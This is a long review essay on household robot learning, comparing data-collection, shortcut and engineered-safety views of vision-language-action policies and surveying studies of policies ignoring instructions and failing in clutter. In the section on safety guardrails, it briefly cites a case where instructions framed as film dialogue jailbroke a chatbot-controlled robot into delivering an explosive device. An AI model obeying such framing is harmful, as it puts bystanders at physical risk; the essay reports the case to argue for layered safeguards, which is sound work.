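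Both camps agree that more recordings of the same tasks in the same rooms add little, but they disagree about whether collecting widely is enough. π0.5 improved as its data came from more homes. The shortcut camp can explain this too, since recording the same chores in many homes pairs each chore with different rooms. The data camp can reply that large-scale collection will produce most of these pairings without anyone planning them.

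But ordinary homes also pair objects with rooms. Pillows are mostly in bedrooms and mugs mostly in kitchens, so a dataset like Figure's Index will contain those pairings at any size unless someone deliberately breaks them. Recording every combination is impossible, since ten objects, ten rooms and ten camera positions already make a thousand. Xing and colleagues advise holding fixed whatever is hard to vary and systematically varying the factors that matter most. Their experiments involved at most a few objects and ten viewpoints, so they don't show how many combinations a company with millions of hours of recordings would still need to record deliberately.

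## The view that a learned policy needs an engineered system around it

If nobody knows how many combinations of object, room and camera a company must record, robots will enter homes before the recordings are complete. The engineered-system view starts from that prospect. It is compatible with the other two views, since a policy needs something to keep the arm from moving unsafely whether it fails for lack of data or because of a shortcut. Its supporters disagree about which parts people should build by hand.

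### Goldberg's data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg bases his argument on the shortage of robot training data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings. Training robots requires video paired with motor commands, which the internet doesn't supply. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover exact finger movements from it.

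His remedy is to put robots to work now on narrow jobs and save the data they record. To make them reliable enough, he would combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning motion planners, feedback controllers and other modules based on geometry and physics, which engineers can test, repair and replace one at a time. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, builds parcel-sorting machines this way. In four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data. That is about seven seconds per package, or roughly 500 packages an hour. A machine drops a "few" packages an hour, so its failure rate is under 1%.

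Goldberg has a stake in this approach, but he concedes that end-to-end models will eventually win. He argues that this will take a long time, and parts of that argument are out of date. At about 50,000 hours a day, Figure's Index dataset grows by nearly six years daily and would reach 100,000 years in under five decades even if collection never sped up. Index records people rather than motor commands, so it doesn't count by Goldberg's standard, but Helix 2.5 did far better in unfamiliar homes with it than without it. No one has shown, either, that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot.

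His plan also suits a warehouse better than a home. A sorting machine pays for itself with one skill at one station, and a person can pick up what it drops. A household robot with only one skill has far fewer buyers, and a glass it drops may break.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks the companies building humanoids are collecting the wrong data. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he finds that three successes of end-to-end learning each have a hand-engineered front end. Speech recognisers learn from sound that engineers have cut into short frames and split into frequency bands. Image classifiers learn through a network designed to treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in the image. Language models learn from text that another program has broken into tokens.

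Engineers have no established way to record, store and play back touch, though people depend on the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in each hand. Brooks describes a laboratory film in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A video of her hands would record the movements but not the touch signals that guided them.

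He also doubts that a policy is the right thing to learn. A policy maps current sensor readings to an immediate action, whereas a person seems to follow a plan and adjust it by touch.

Robots using cameras have since done more than this argument suggests. Brooks supports his case with a list of everyday challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, who designed the key and peanut-butter tasks that Physical Intelligence later did without force sensing. The woman with numb fingers also lit her match eventually. The argument is stronger where the camera sees nothing. Brooks gives the example of finding an object by feel in the inner pocket of a bag, and reaching behind the plates in a full cupboard is a similar case.

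His essay also describes a hazard that better perception would not remove. A walking humanoid stays upright by pumping energy into its legs, and if it falls anyway, the legs can strike whatever is nearby. He estimates that doubling a robot's height takes about eight times the energy, so the safety of small humanoids is little evidence that large ones are safe. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks, but few kitchens are large enough for that.

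### A policy inside rules and checkpoints

Goldberg and Brooks are mainly concerned with whether robots can do the work, while George Pappas and his colleagues are concerned with harm. In *Beyond alignment* (2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, with Pappas as senior author, argue that robots need several layers of safeguards that take account of context. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), a summary from the GRASP Lab at Pappas's university, lists three measures: explicit written rules for the AI model, safety checkpoints at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes information about safety. The third measure relies on learning, so the proposed remedy is not entirely an engineered system around the policy.

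The same movement can be safe or dangerous depending on context. Pappas's example is that a robot may pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A chatbot can refuse to explain bomb-making to anyone who asks, but a list of forbidden movements can't separate the two pours. The group also has evidence that a single guardrail can fail. In one case it cites, instructions written as film dialogue got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device. That case involved a hostile user, so it is weaker evidence about honest requests in a cluttered kitchen.

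*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, traces the same shift over a longer period, from component failures in industrial robots, to contact forces in robots that work beside people, to unsafe decisions in places a robot only partly observes. The older hazards remain alongside the new one.

Several safeguards could surround a learned policy that controls a robot arm returning a red mug to its counter. One checkpoint could reject an instruction to throw the mug, and another could reject a plan that takes it over a baby's chair. A safety filter could slow or block a commanded movement that breaks a stated limit, and a runtime monitor could stop the arm and ask for help if the attempt seemed to be failing. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide these safeguards into layers that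 evaluate and layers that intervene. They want both throughout the robot's software because they consider end-to-end policies insufficient where tasks and surroundings are open-ended.

Someone has to specify the limits that an engineered safety system enforces. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a safety module as the last stage of several existing robot models, and reports consistently safe execution with little loss in task performance. But experts have to specify the constraints for each task and robot, which is demanding, according to the paper. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), automates this step. It reasons about the situation to produce safety rules, then computes a plan that obeys them. The plan can be no safer than the rules, and if the robot overlooks a hand beside the mug, the system may never produce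 a rule about it.

The same problem limits how much extra checkpoints help. Suppose two checkpoints each miss 10% of dangerous movements. If their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous movements get past both. If both rely on the same camera, they can miss the same movements, such as when the kettle hides the hand, and up to 10% get past both. Extra checkpoints help much more when they use different sensors.

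### What it took to run a policy on one arm

Some engineers find they need a surrounding system before they even consider safety. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to get two open VLAs working on a UR5e, a widely used industrial arm. They fed the first, OpenVLA, recorded images from its own training data, and it predicted movements of the right shape but about 30 to 40% too small. When OpenVLA controlled the live arm, the arm moved in one direction and then stalled. Moving the objects made no visible difference.

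They then trained it further on their own datasets of 30 to 120 recordings each. The training error quickly fell to almost zero, and it did much the same when they replaced the pictures with black images. The second model, OpenVLA-OFT, moved smoothly but drifted steadily away from the intended path. A much simpler behaviour-cloning network, trained on the same data, drifted less than either model.

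Hochedel and Lalonde conclude that deployment is a system-level problem. Coordinate frames, timing, image processing and command scaling must match across recording, training and execution, and small mismatches add up. They recommend that a VLA propose movements and a conventional feedback controller carry them out, though they accept that this sacrifices some of the generality that makes VLAs attractive.

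The study covers two older models and evaluates paths by their shape instead of counting successes, so it can't show how common these problems are. The black-image result also fits the shortcut view, because most of the recordings came from scripted motions, which may have been regular enough to predict without the images. A feedback controller could reduce the drift, but it would still carry out a movement toward where the apple used to be.

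### A general model that calls skills

The other design replaces the VLA with a frontier vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that reads text and images and was not built for robots. This model decides what to do and calls separate programs that each perform one movement skill. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, applies this design to the Unitree G1 humanoid, with OpenAI's GPT Astra as the general model. The system works in four steps.

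1. **Explore.** The robot walks around an unfamiliar kitchen while Astra chooses where it should look. It saves wide-angle video, depth-camera images, laser scans and its own joint positions.
2. **Build a spatial memory.** Astra uses these records to build a simulated copy of the room. Together with stored images, the copy lets the model reason about things the camera can't currently see.
3. **Choose a skill and a target.** The library includes navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking from a drawer. To pick, the model selects an object in the camera image. To place, it selects a point in space.
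4. **Return the outcome.** Each skill reports its result in a common format. Skills correct small errors with local retries, and the model can change its next decision if an action has failed.

In one demonstration, a person says they forgot their medicine and asks the robot to fetch it and throw out a bad carton. The medicine is out of view, so the model uses stored images to find the drawer that holds it. The robot opens the drawer with its right hand, takes out the medicine and hands it over, then discards the carton with its left hand. In the other demonstration, it gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and discards spoiled milk and juice. Nobody trained the robot on that kitchen or taught it a new policy for the tasks.

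Returning outcomes to the model matters because errors multiply. Suppose a job takes ten skill calls and each works 95% of the time. All ten succeed in 0.95^10, or about 60%, of attempts. If the model detects every failure and gets one retry that also works 95% of the time, each call succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job about 98%. A retry only helps if the model detects the failure and the situation is still recoverable, which it isn't if a bottle has smashed, for example.

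The HomeBody demonstrations cover two tasks in one kitchen, which is too few to establish a success rate. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a robot video may show the one good attempt in a hundred, in a scene arranged to avoid trouble. The demonstrations also do not show what happens when someone moves the medicine after the robot has mapped the room, or when a child walks through. The robot is also slower than it appears in the clip of it picking from a drawer, which plays at up to 14 times real speed.

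*Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025) reports that an earlier planner-and-skills system on the same type of robot completed a full pick-and-place sequence, without gripping the object, in 29 of 40 trials (72.5%). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 84%.

### How much control to give a language model

How well a general model performs depends heavily on what it controls. In *Claude plays robotics*, a 2026 study for Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues connected language models from several companies to robots in different ways, mostly in simulation.

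| What the model controls | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's movements, one command at a time | Kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove | 0 to 5.5% success |
| A VLA's proposed movements, which it can accept, edit or replace | The same kitchen tasks | Far better than direct control, but worse than the VLA alone |
| The same | Three new tasks the VLA never completed | A small gain from the strongest models |
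| Walking speed and direction, with a trained policy moving the legs | Eleven navigation tasks for a four-legged robot | Best score 54 out of 100 |

The kitchen results show that a more capable model can be a worse supervisor. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, supervised worse than two older Claude models on familiar tasks because it overrode the VLA too often. On the new tasks, where the VLA needed overriding, it was the only model to complete a significant share. A supervisor therefore has to recognize when the policy can't handle a task, though this was tested in only 36 trials per model.

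A cursor raised Mythos Preview's direct-control success on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The model could move it over the gripper camera's picture to read off the object and its distance. Depth maps and labelled outlines barely helped.

On a real four-legged robot, the models' mistakes were mainly spatial. One misjudged a small bin to be off to the left, walked the robot into it, and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Another charged at its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. None completed a lap of the office corridors. HomeBody used a later model with a map, which addresses some of these failures. Newer models generally supervised and navigated better than their predecessors.

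### The reply from the end-to-end side

Supporters of end-to-end learning object that a system loses information at every boundary between modules. If a detector passes on only the mug's position, the planner cannot take into account that the mug is full. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions, the weaker, older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse because they had been using details that the descriptions left out. If that pattern continues, a verbal interface will hurt performance more as models get better. π0.5 avoids some of this loss by producing its intermediate instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", in the same network that processes the images and generates the movement.

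Skill libraries have a related weakness, because the general model can only call skills that someone has written. HomeBody opens a drawer by hooking the handle and walking backward. A drawer that has no handle and opens when pressed needs a skill that isn't in the library, however well the general model understands the drawer. An end-to-end policy might also fail at that drawer, but more recordings could teach it to open the drawer without an engineer defining a new skill. Modular designers can answer that a skill may itself be a learned policy, but that makes the two approaches harder to tell apart and brings the failures of learned policies into each learned skill.

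Another objection is that engineered methods have a poor record in manipulation. Brooks concedes that decades of mathematical and geometrical work on robot hands produced nothing like human dexterity. His Roomba succeeded in homes, but it stays on the floor and doesn't grasp objects. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Goldberg and Brooks both discuss, Rich Sutton argues that methods relying on computation and learning overtake those built on human knowledge. Goldberg accepts this for robots in the long run.

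This history is evidence against hand-built perception and hand-built skills. It is much weaker evidence against limits on what the arm may do, because a cap on speed or force works without recognising objects. But a cap strict enough to make every pour of hot water safe would also stop the robot making tea. With a looser cap, the system has to recognise a hand beside the mug using learned perception, which can miss the hand for the same reasons the policy does.

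## Does the instruction or the scene decide which object is taken?

The three views differ on what to expect when the request changes but every object in a kitchen stays where it is. On the data-gap view, a policy should take the newly requested object as long as its training covered that object and the movement needed to grasp it, so mistakes should cluster on unfamiliar things. On the shortcut view, the policy should keep reaching for the object that training paired with that scene, even if the newly requested one is familiar. The engineered-system view does not predict which object the arm will choose, but it implies that a separate part should identify the target so that a person or program can check the choice before the arm moves.

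### Why a high success rate leaves the question open

Many VLA researchers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. Hou and Zhao (2026) add in *LangGap* that in most of LIBERO, each table layout comes with only one task. A policy that recognises the layout can therefore complete the task without using the instruction.

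In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three VLAs on LIBERO without instructions to test how well a policy could perform by recognition alone.

| Policy | Average success with instructions | Average success without | Success without, on the "Goal" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

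The ten Goal tasks share a single scene, so a policy can't tell from the image which one to do. A policy that always did the same task would score 10%, and π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT scored about that. *LangForce* (2026) describes a similar check in another simulator. Across 24 tasks, a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials and one trained normally succeeded in 47.8%, a difference too small to show which policy had received instructions.

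### Asking for something else in the same scene

Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's layouts but gives each a different task that the arm could physically do. Its 50 tasks fall into four groups: reaching for things that were only background in training, swapping one target for another, doing longer jobs with new targets, and handling objects absent from the fine-tuning data. (Fine-tuning means training an existing policy further on a smaller set of recordings, here LIBERO's own.) Each policy attempted each task 50 times. The grounding rate is how often the gripper touched the requested object, and the success rate is how often the arm finished the job.

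π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and succeeded in 13.2%. In 60.9% it completed the old task, which nobody had asked for. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 4.7% and completed the old task in 78.6%. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the unseen objects should have been the hardest. But π0.5's grounding rate was 20.7% for unseen objects and 11.4% for swapped targets. The groups differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

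The researchers also removed the habitual object from the table and kept the new instruction. Averaged over the three policies, grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20.0% to 40.0%. In many of the failed trials, then, the policy could have found and reached the right object but went for the habitual one instead. Some of the gain may come from the table being less crowded.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on real robots in six scenes. The new target was always visible and within reach, and the kind of movement and the destination stayed the same. π0.5 went for the old target in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, went for the old one in 94.2% and the requested one in 4.2%. In simulation, π0.5's figures were 86.5% and 13.0%. Every simulated object had appeared in the training data, so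 unfamiliar objects can't explain the failure. Two policies that also learn to predict future camera images went for the requested object in under 2% of simulated trials.

### What the network's internal states reveal

Jiang and colleagues found that the words of the instruction do affect the network. When they replaced instructions with random sentences, like "Please inspect the rusty umbrella carefully", π0.5's success on LIBERO's object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%.

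The researchers also trained probes, which are small, separate classifiers, on two of the policies. They ran each policy on 60 simulated and 36 real combinations of scene and requested object, and recorded the numbers the network computed for the words of the instruction. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the requested object from those numbers. On combinations held out from the fitting, the predictions were almost always right, even though the same policies usually reached for the wrong object.

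A probe shows that information is present in the states it reads, but not that the action generator uses it. These probes also read the states for the instruction's own words, where a trace of the word "milk" is unsurprising. Recovering the word doesn't establish that the network has connected it to the carton on the table, as grounding requires.

Each step of a policy's computation draws on the images, the words and the joint readings with varying weights, called attention. Jiang and colleagues analyzed these weights to estimate how much the words contributed to the computation of π0.5's actions. The words' share was 26 to 28% in LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot, and under 2% in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. A small share need not mean a small influence, since one word can decide between two objects. Giving π0.5 random sentences as instructions in RoboTwin cut its success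 by a third, from 72.8% to 48.9%, about the same proportion as on LIBERO's object tasks.

Fine-tuning also changed how π0.5 represented instructions. Its internal states had grouped them by requested object, but after fine-tuning the middle layers grouped them mostly by scene. This fits the shortcut view, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the change causes the wrong choices. To show that, someone would have to alter those internal states directly and see whether the arm changed its target.

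Policies also differ in which habit they fall back on. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), three VLAs returned to the spot used for the scene's usual task, while the π models went to where the *requested* object had stood in training, even if it was now somewhere else. The instruction did steer the π models, but toward a remembered location. This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' trials, in which π0.5 mostly went for the old object. Differences in the scenes or model versions may explain the conflict. Neither study found that the policies reliably went to the requested object in view.

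### Nonsense, absent objects and false assumptions

In a home, some requests don't match any object in the scene. Zhou and colleagues tried several such requests on policies trained to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they typed "fdsgfdsgsd" instead of the instruction, the arm still went for the dressing. When they swapped the bottle for a can of alphabet soup, it grasped the soup, and when they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle used to be. They present these as examples and don't report how often each happened.

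The instruction can matter for some decisions and not for others. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes tests of six trained policies in simulation with empty, meaningless and impossible instructions. On two versions of GR00T, the instruction determined which task the robot did but not whether it started moving. The researchers tried three ways to keep a robot still:

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six policies.
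- A gate compared the first chunk of actions with the chunk for an empty instruction, and held the robot if they were nearly equal. It worked on five of the six.
- Further training to hold still prevented the policy from completing any task on empty or meaningless input, but the robot still moved at times, and it also started on impossible requests.

The gate might also stop a robot from acting when its owner asks for the object the scene already suggests, because the two chunks would then be similar.

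*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) distinguishes between kinds of request that a robot should not simply carry out. "Bring me the red mug" has a missing referent if the mug is in the dishwasher, and an ambiguous one if there are two red mugs on the counter, in which case the robot would do better to ask. "Put the mug on the table" has a false premise if the mug is already there. In *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), policies that could do a task under normal conditions often kept pursuing it after one of its premises had become false, and telling them to check the premises did not reliably help. Counting completed tasks would miss this failure, because a robot arm can pursue an impossible goal without reaching it.

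### Longer requests, and instructions about how to act

A policy can also repeat a sequence of actions from training when the instruction asks for something else. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When asked for only the apple, it frequently added the banana, and when asked for the banana first, it often began with the apple.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, found a similar weakness in π0.5. The policy succeeded more than 80% of the time at storing items in a box and closing it, and also at putting a named object on a plate. It followed the instructions when people gave them one at a time, even in new wording. When a single request covered both jobs, it failed all 20 trials, although every object was familiar. Twelve failures came from doing the wrong job or switching at the wrong time, eight from choosing the wrong object or place within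 a job, and none from a physical slip. Typically, the robot put everything in the box. Xu and colleagues' own policy, whose action generator learned from images and movements before it received any words, completed 13 of 20 trials.

People also tell a robot *how* to do something, such as which end of a knife to hold. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts by five VLAs in a simulator. An AI model watched each failure and wrote a short correction. The researchers then reran each attempt from the same starting position with new random numbers and no correction, with the correction, and with the correction reversed, for example by swapping left for right. For the three general-purpose VLAs, a plain retry succeeded on 28.2% of the 390 failures, the correction on 12.8% and the reversed correction on 11.8%. The correction was therefore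 hardly more useful than its opposite. Plain retries did better partly because the corrected runs reused the random numbers from the failed attempt.

Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, in which one instruction usually covers a whole recording. They labeled each segment of 43,771 recordings with a sentence describing the robot's movement and retrained the policies. The arm then moved in the direction the correction specified in about 84% of trials, compared with 53% for policies trained for as long on the original instructions and 50% expected by chance.

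However, task success did not rise consistently. In a harder test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and only the instruction identified the open side. Every successful attempt went over the barrier. The policies also did no better than chance when told which end of the carrot to grip or where on a towel to put a spoon. The added sentences mostly described directions of movement and seldom mentioned parts of objects, so the policies had learned to respond to the kind of words that were useful in training. The experiments covered one simulated arm and short tasks.

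This is a problem for systems that steer a VLA with words. When a supervising model gave the three general-purpose VLAs a new instruction at every check, their average success rate fell from 69.4% to 56.5%.

### Amplifying the instruction's effect

If the instruction shifts a policy's movement in the right direction but too weakly, a program can exaggerate the shift. Fang and colleagues call this counterfactual action guidance:

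a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the movement the network predicts from the images alone, a₁ is its prediction from the images and the instruction, and ω is a number the engineer chooses. With ω = 1 the policy behaves as before.

Suppose the mug the policy usually takes is to the left of the gripper, the requested bowl is 2 cm to the right, and rightward movement is positive. Without an instruction, the policy moves −4 cm. With "fetch the bowl" it moves −1 cm, so the instruction adds +3 cm but the arm still goes left. Multiplying the instruction's contribution by ω = 1.5 gives −4 + 1.5 × 3 = +0.5 cm, which moves the arm toward the bowl. Setting ω = 2 gives +2 cm and reaches the bowl, while ω = 3 gives +5 cm and overshoots. If the policy predicts the same movement with and without the instruction (a₁ = a₀), no value of ω helps.

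The prediction without words can come from the same policy with a blank instruction or from a separate network trained only on images. On LIBERO-CF with ω = 1.5, the blank-instruction method raised π0.5's grounding rate from 30.8% to 40.5% and its success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. The separate network raised them to 46.3% and 21.7%. It also cut completions of the old task by 24.7 points, about three times as much as it raised success on the new one, so many trials ended with neither task done. Computing a chunk took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80, and the separate network nearly doubled the memory needed. On a real arm, the separate network improved grounding by an average of 9.4 points and success by 17.2.

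### Is narrow fine-tuning to blame?

Supporters of the data-gap view can reply that these experiments mostly tested policies fine-tuned on scenes with one or a few tasks each. Such data produce a habit by design, much like the paired kitchens. Physical Intelligence's broadly trained π0.5 took the named object in at least 86% of trials in kitchens it had never seen. Its training data also include recordings of a person talking the robot through a job step by step, so that one scene comes with many instructions.

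Two results support this reply. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated scenes in which the layout, the four objects on the table and the requested target all varied at random. It then followed the instruction in 98% of trials with familiar objects, where guessing would give about 25%. The rate fell to 62% with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, as the data-gap view predicts. Fang and colleagues, for their part, gave π0.5 20 real demonstrations of one main task per scene and zero, one or two of each alternative. They then tested four alternative tasks ten times each:

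| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two counterexamples made a large difference, even alongside 20 recordings of the habit. Some of the gain probably came from the policy learning the movements themselves, such as lowering a cup into a basket.

Hou and Zhao's results are less encouraging. They also kept the layout fixed and added recordings of new tasks. Success rose from 0% to 90% when they trained on a single task, but only from 0% to 28% when they trained on many. A kitchen counter allows many tasks. Narrow fine-tuning also occurs outside laboratory experiments. Figure adapted a separate policy for each of its three chores, and a robot that learns from its own work in one home would collect recordings of the same few requests in the same rooms.

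The 86% does not settle the question either. A policy has no habit tied to an unfamiliar kitchen, so the instruction rarely conflicts with a habit there. For a decisive experiment, testers would take a broadly trained policy before any narrow fine-tuning. They would run it in rooms from its training data where the robot nearly always did one task, and in unfamiliar rooms with the same objects. In each room, they would request every reachable object in turn, starting the robot from the same position each time, and count how often the arm went to the requested object, the habitual one or neither.

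If narrow fine-tuning is the cause, the policy should follow instructions at least as well in rooms it was trained in as in new ones. If scene habits persist after broad training, it should follow instructions *less* often in the training rooms, despite having more data from them, which a data gap would not easily explain. The testers could then measure how much task variety a room needs by fine-tuning copies of the policy on equal numbers of demonstrations, spread over one, two or five tasks per room. Choosing the rooms requires the training recordings, so the company that trained the policy would have to run the experiment or share the recordings.

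## Misleading visual cues and obstruction in clutter

A policy that responds to its instruction can still fail on a crowded counter. When told to pick up a mug, it may have learned to associate the mug with a certain spot or with the object beside it, and so fail when either changes. It may grasp something that resembles the mug. It may also reach for the right mug and hit the pot in front of it.

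### When a position or a neighbour stands in for the target

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, measured how much policies rely on objects being in their usual places. In their simulation, an arm had to grasp whichever of five objects the instruction named: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker. At first, each object stayed within its own small patch of the table, and its position varied about as much as in LIBERO. The researchers then enlarged the patches, and finally let every object lie anywhere. They fine-tuned SmolVLA separately for each arrangement and ran 100 trials.

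| Where each object could lie | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own patch, 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Its own patch, 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Its own patch, 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm area | 2% | 12% | 4% |

With patches, the arm nearly always ended up close to the named object, but a policy can do that by learning which patch goes with which word. Once objects could lie anywhere, the arm grasped something in 12 trials, but the named object in only 2 of them. Choosing among the five objects at random would give about the same result (12 ÷ 5 = 2.4).

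The researchers also trained SmolVLA with each object in three of the five small patches, then tested it with the objects in the other two. Success fell from 44% on object-patch pairings seen in training to 0% on new ones. The arm still grasped something in 31% of the trials with new pairings, and about a fifth of those grasps would have been correct if it had chosen objects at random. It was probably reaching for a patch where the named object had been during training and grasping whatever was there.

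Emukpere and colleagues conclude that these policies learn to grasp but not to connect the instruction with the right object. One of their checks only partly supports this. With a single object on the table, SmolVLA still succeeded in just 15% of trials when the object could lie anywhere. Much of the drop in success in the hardest setting is therefore a failure to find and grasp objects at all. The new pairings of objects and patches are better evidence of a position shortcut, since every object and every patch was familiar.

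A policy can also come to rely on the objects around its target. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained ACT in simulation to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration, always in the same colours and places. ACT succeeded in 89% of trials with the six cubes present and in 23% without them. In the trials without them, the arm still touched the red cube 87% of the time but lifted it only 54% of the time, so the policy could usually find the cube, but removing the others disrupted the movements that followed. A policy trained on a messy kitchen counter could fail in the same way when the counter is tidied.

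### Look-alikes, and the moment they matter

In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a real robot take a named item out of a tight cluster, which required pushing the neighbours aside first. When asked for a grape, π0.5 often took an eggplant or just pushed around it. Both were purple, but their shapes were quite different. The eggplant, unlike the grape, had been a target in π0.5's 30 demonstrations, so familiarity may have contributed as much as colour to the mistake. In a simpler task, an unrelated object already on the plate often kept π0.5 from moving at all, perhaps because an object on the plate had meant the task was finished in training.

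Some look-alikes differ only in who owns them. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) placed an owner's item, such as a cup or a slipper, beside two others of the same kind. When asked to select "my slipper", for example, π0.5 chose correctly in 30% of trials, no better than guessing among three. Text-based methods, such as adding a written description of the item, raised this to 40–45%. A company can't collect recordings of every customer's cup in advance, so some of the information needed to recognize it has to come from the owner.

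Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, worked out which resemblance misleads a policy, and at which stage. They trained ACT on 100 uncluttered simulated demonstrations of putting an object into a container, with both at random positions. Without clutter it succeeded 99.7% of the time. The researchers then added competitors and scored each stage separately:

- With three extra objects in the target's colour, the arm picked the right one in only 39.2% of trials. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time and, after a lift, placed it 95.5% of the time. Multiplied together, these give about 35% for the whole task.
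- With two extra containers in the right container's shape, the arm picked the right object 97.5% of the time. But after picking and lifting it, the arm placed it correctly only 33.9% of the time.

The policy could still perform the movements, but it applied them to the wrong items. Colour misled it about which object to choose, and shape misled it about which container, though Chavan and colleagues caution that this might reverse with other objects. With every kind of competitor present at once, the policy completed the whole task 14.0% of the time.

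A second bowl on the counter becomes a problem only when the arm has to put down the mug it is carrying. A safeguard that checks the target before the arm moves would catch a wrong choice of mug but miss a wrong choice of bowl, so it would have to check again before the gripper opens.

### Blocked arms and blocked cameras

Clutter can block the arm even when the policy has chosen the right object. In *ProgVLA*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on ten real-world tasks, eight in a toy kitchen and two on a white table, and analysed its 32 failures in 100 trials. In ten, another object was in the way, such as a green cup or a pot between the arm and the red cup. In eight, the gripper didn't open in time, and in four the arm took the wrong toy animal. The policy was tested in the same rooms it was trained in, with starting arrangements that matched the training data, so an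 unfamiliar kitchen can't explain the obstructions.

The count also depends heavily on which objects are on the table. All four wrong grasps happened on the white table, which held five soft sea animals, including two whales. Mistaken identity therefore caused four of the six failures in the 20 trials there. A family's counter is likely to hold both obstacles and look-alikes, and ten tasks with a handful of toys aren't enough to tell which would cause more failures there.

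Objects, including the one in the gripper, can also block the cameras. In one trial, Xu and colleagues' policy cleared a space and grasped the target but did not go on to place it. The policy kept no record of earlier images, and they suspect it could not see whether the pushing was finished because the arm blocked the fixed camera and the held object blocked the wrist camera. π0.5 sometimes kept pushing with the grape already in its gripper. In another task, Xu and colleagues' policy stopped before fully closing a fridge door, which the wrist camera barely showed.

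### Remedies and what they would cost in a home

One remedy is to remove the clutter from the robot's camera images. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025), a segmentation network outlines every object and a general vision-language model selects the ones the instruction calls for. Software then blanks out the rest and converts what remains into a depth image, without colour or texture, for the VLA. With unfamiliar objects and four distractors, π0 succeeded 11% of the time on ordinary images. Success rose to 57% when each camera's image was masked separately, 70% when the chosen object was matched between the two cameras, and 78% when depth was added. Most of the gain therefore came from selecting the relevant objects.

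Lee and colleagues leave the clutter visible and mark the target instead. Their software detects the cups in view and picks the one that most of the owner's photos match. It then tints that cup red, for example, and changes "my cup" in the instruction to "the red cup". The VLA needs no retraining for the new cup. But the software takes the closest match among the cups it detects, so if the owner's cup were out of view, it would presumably tint someone else's.

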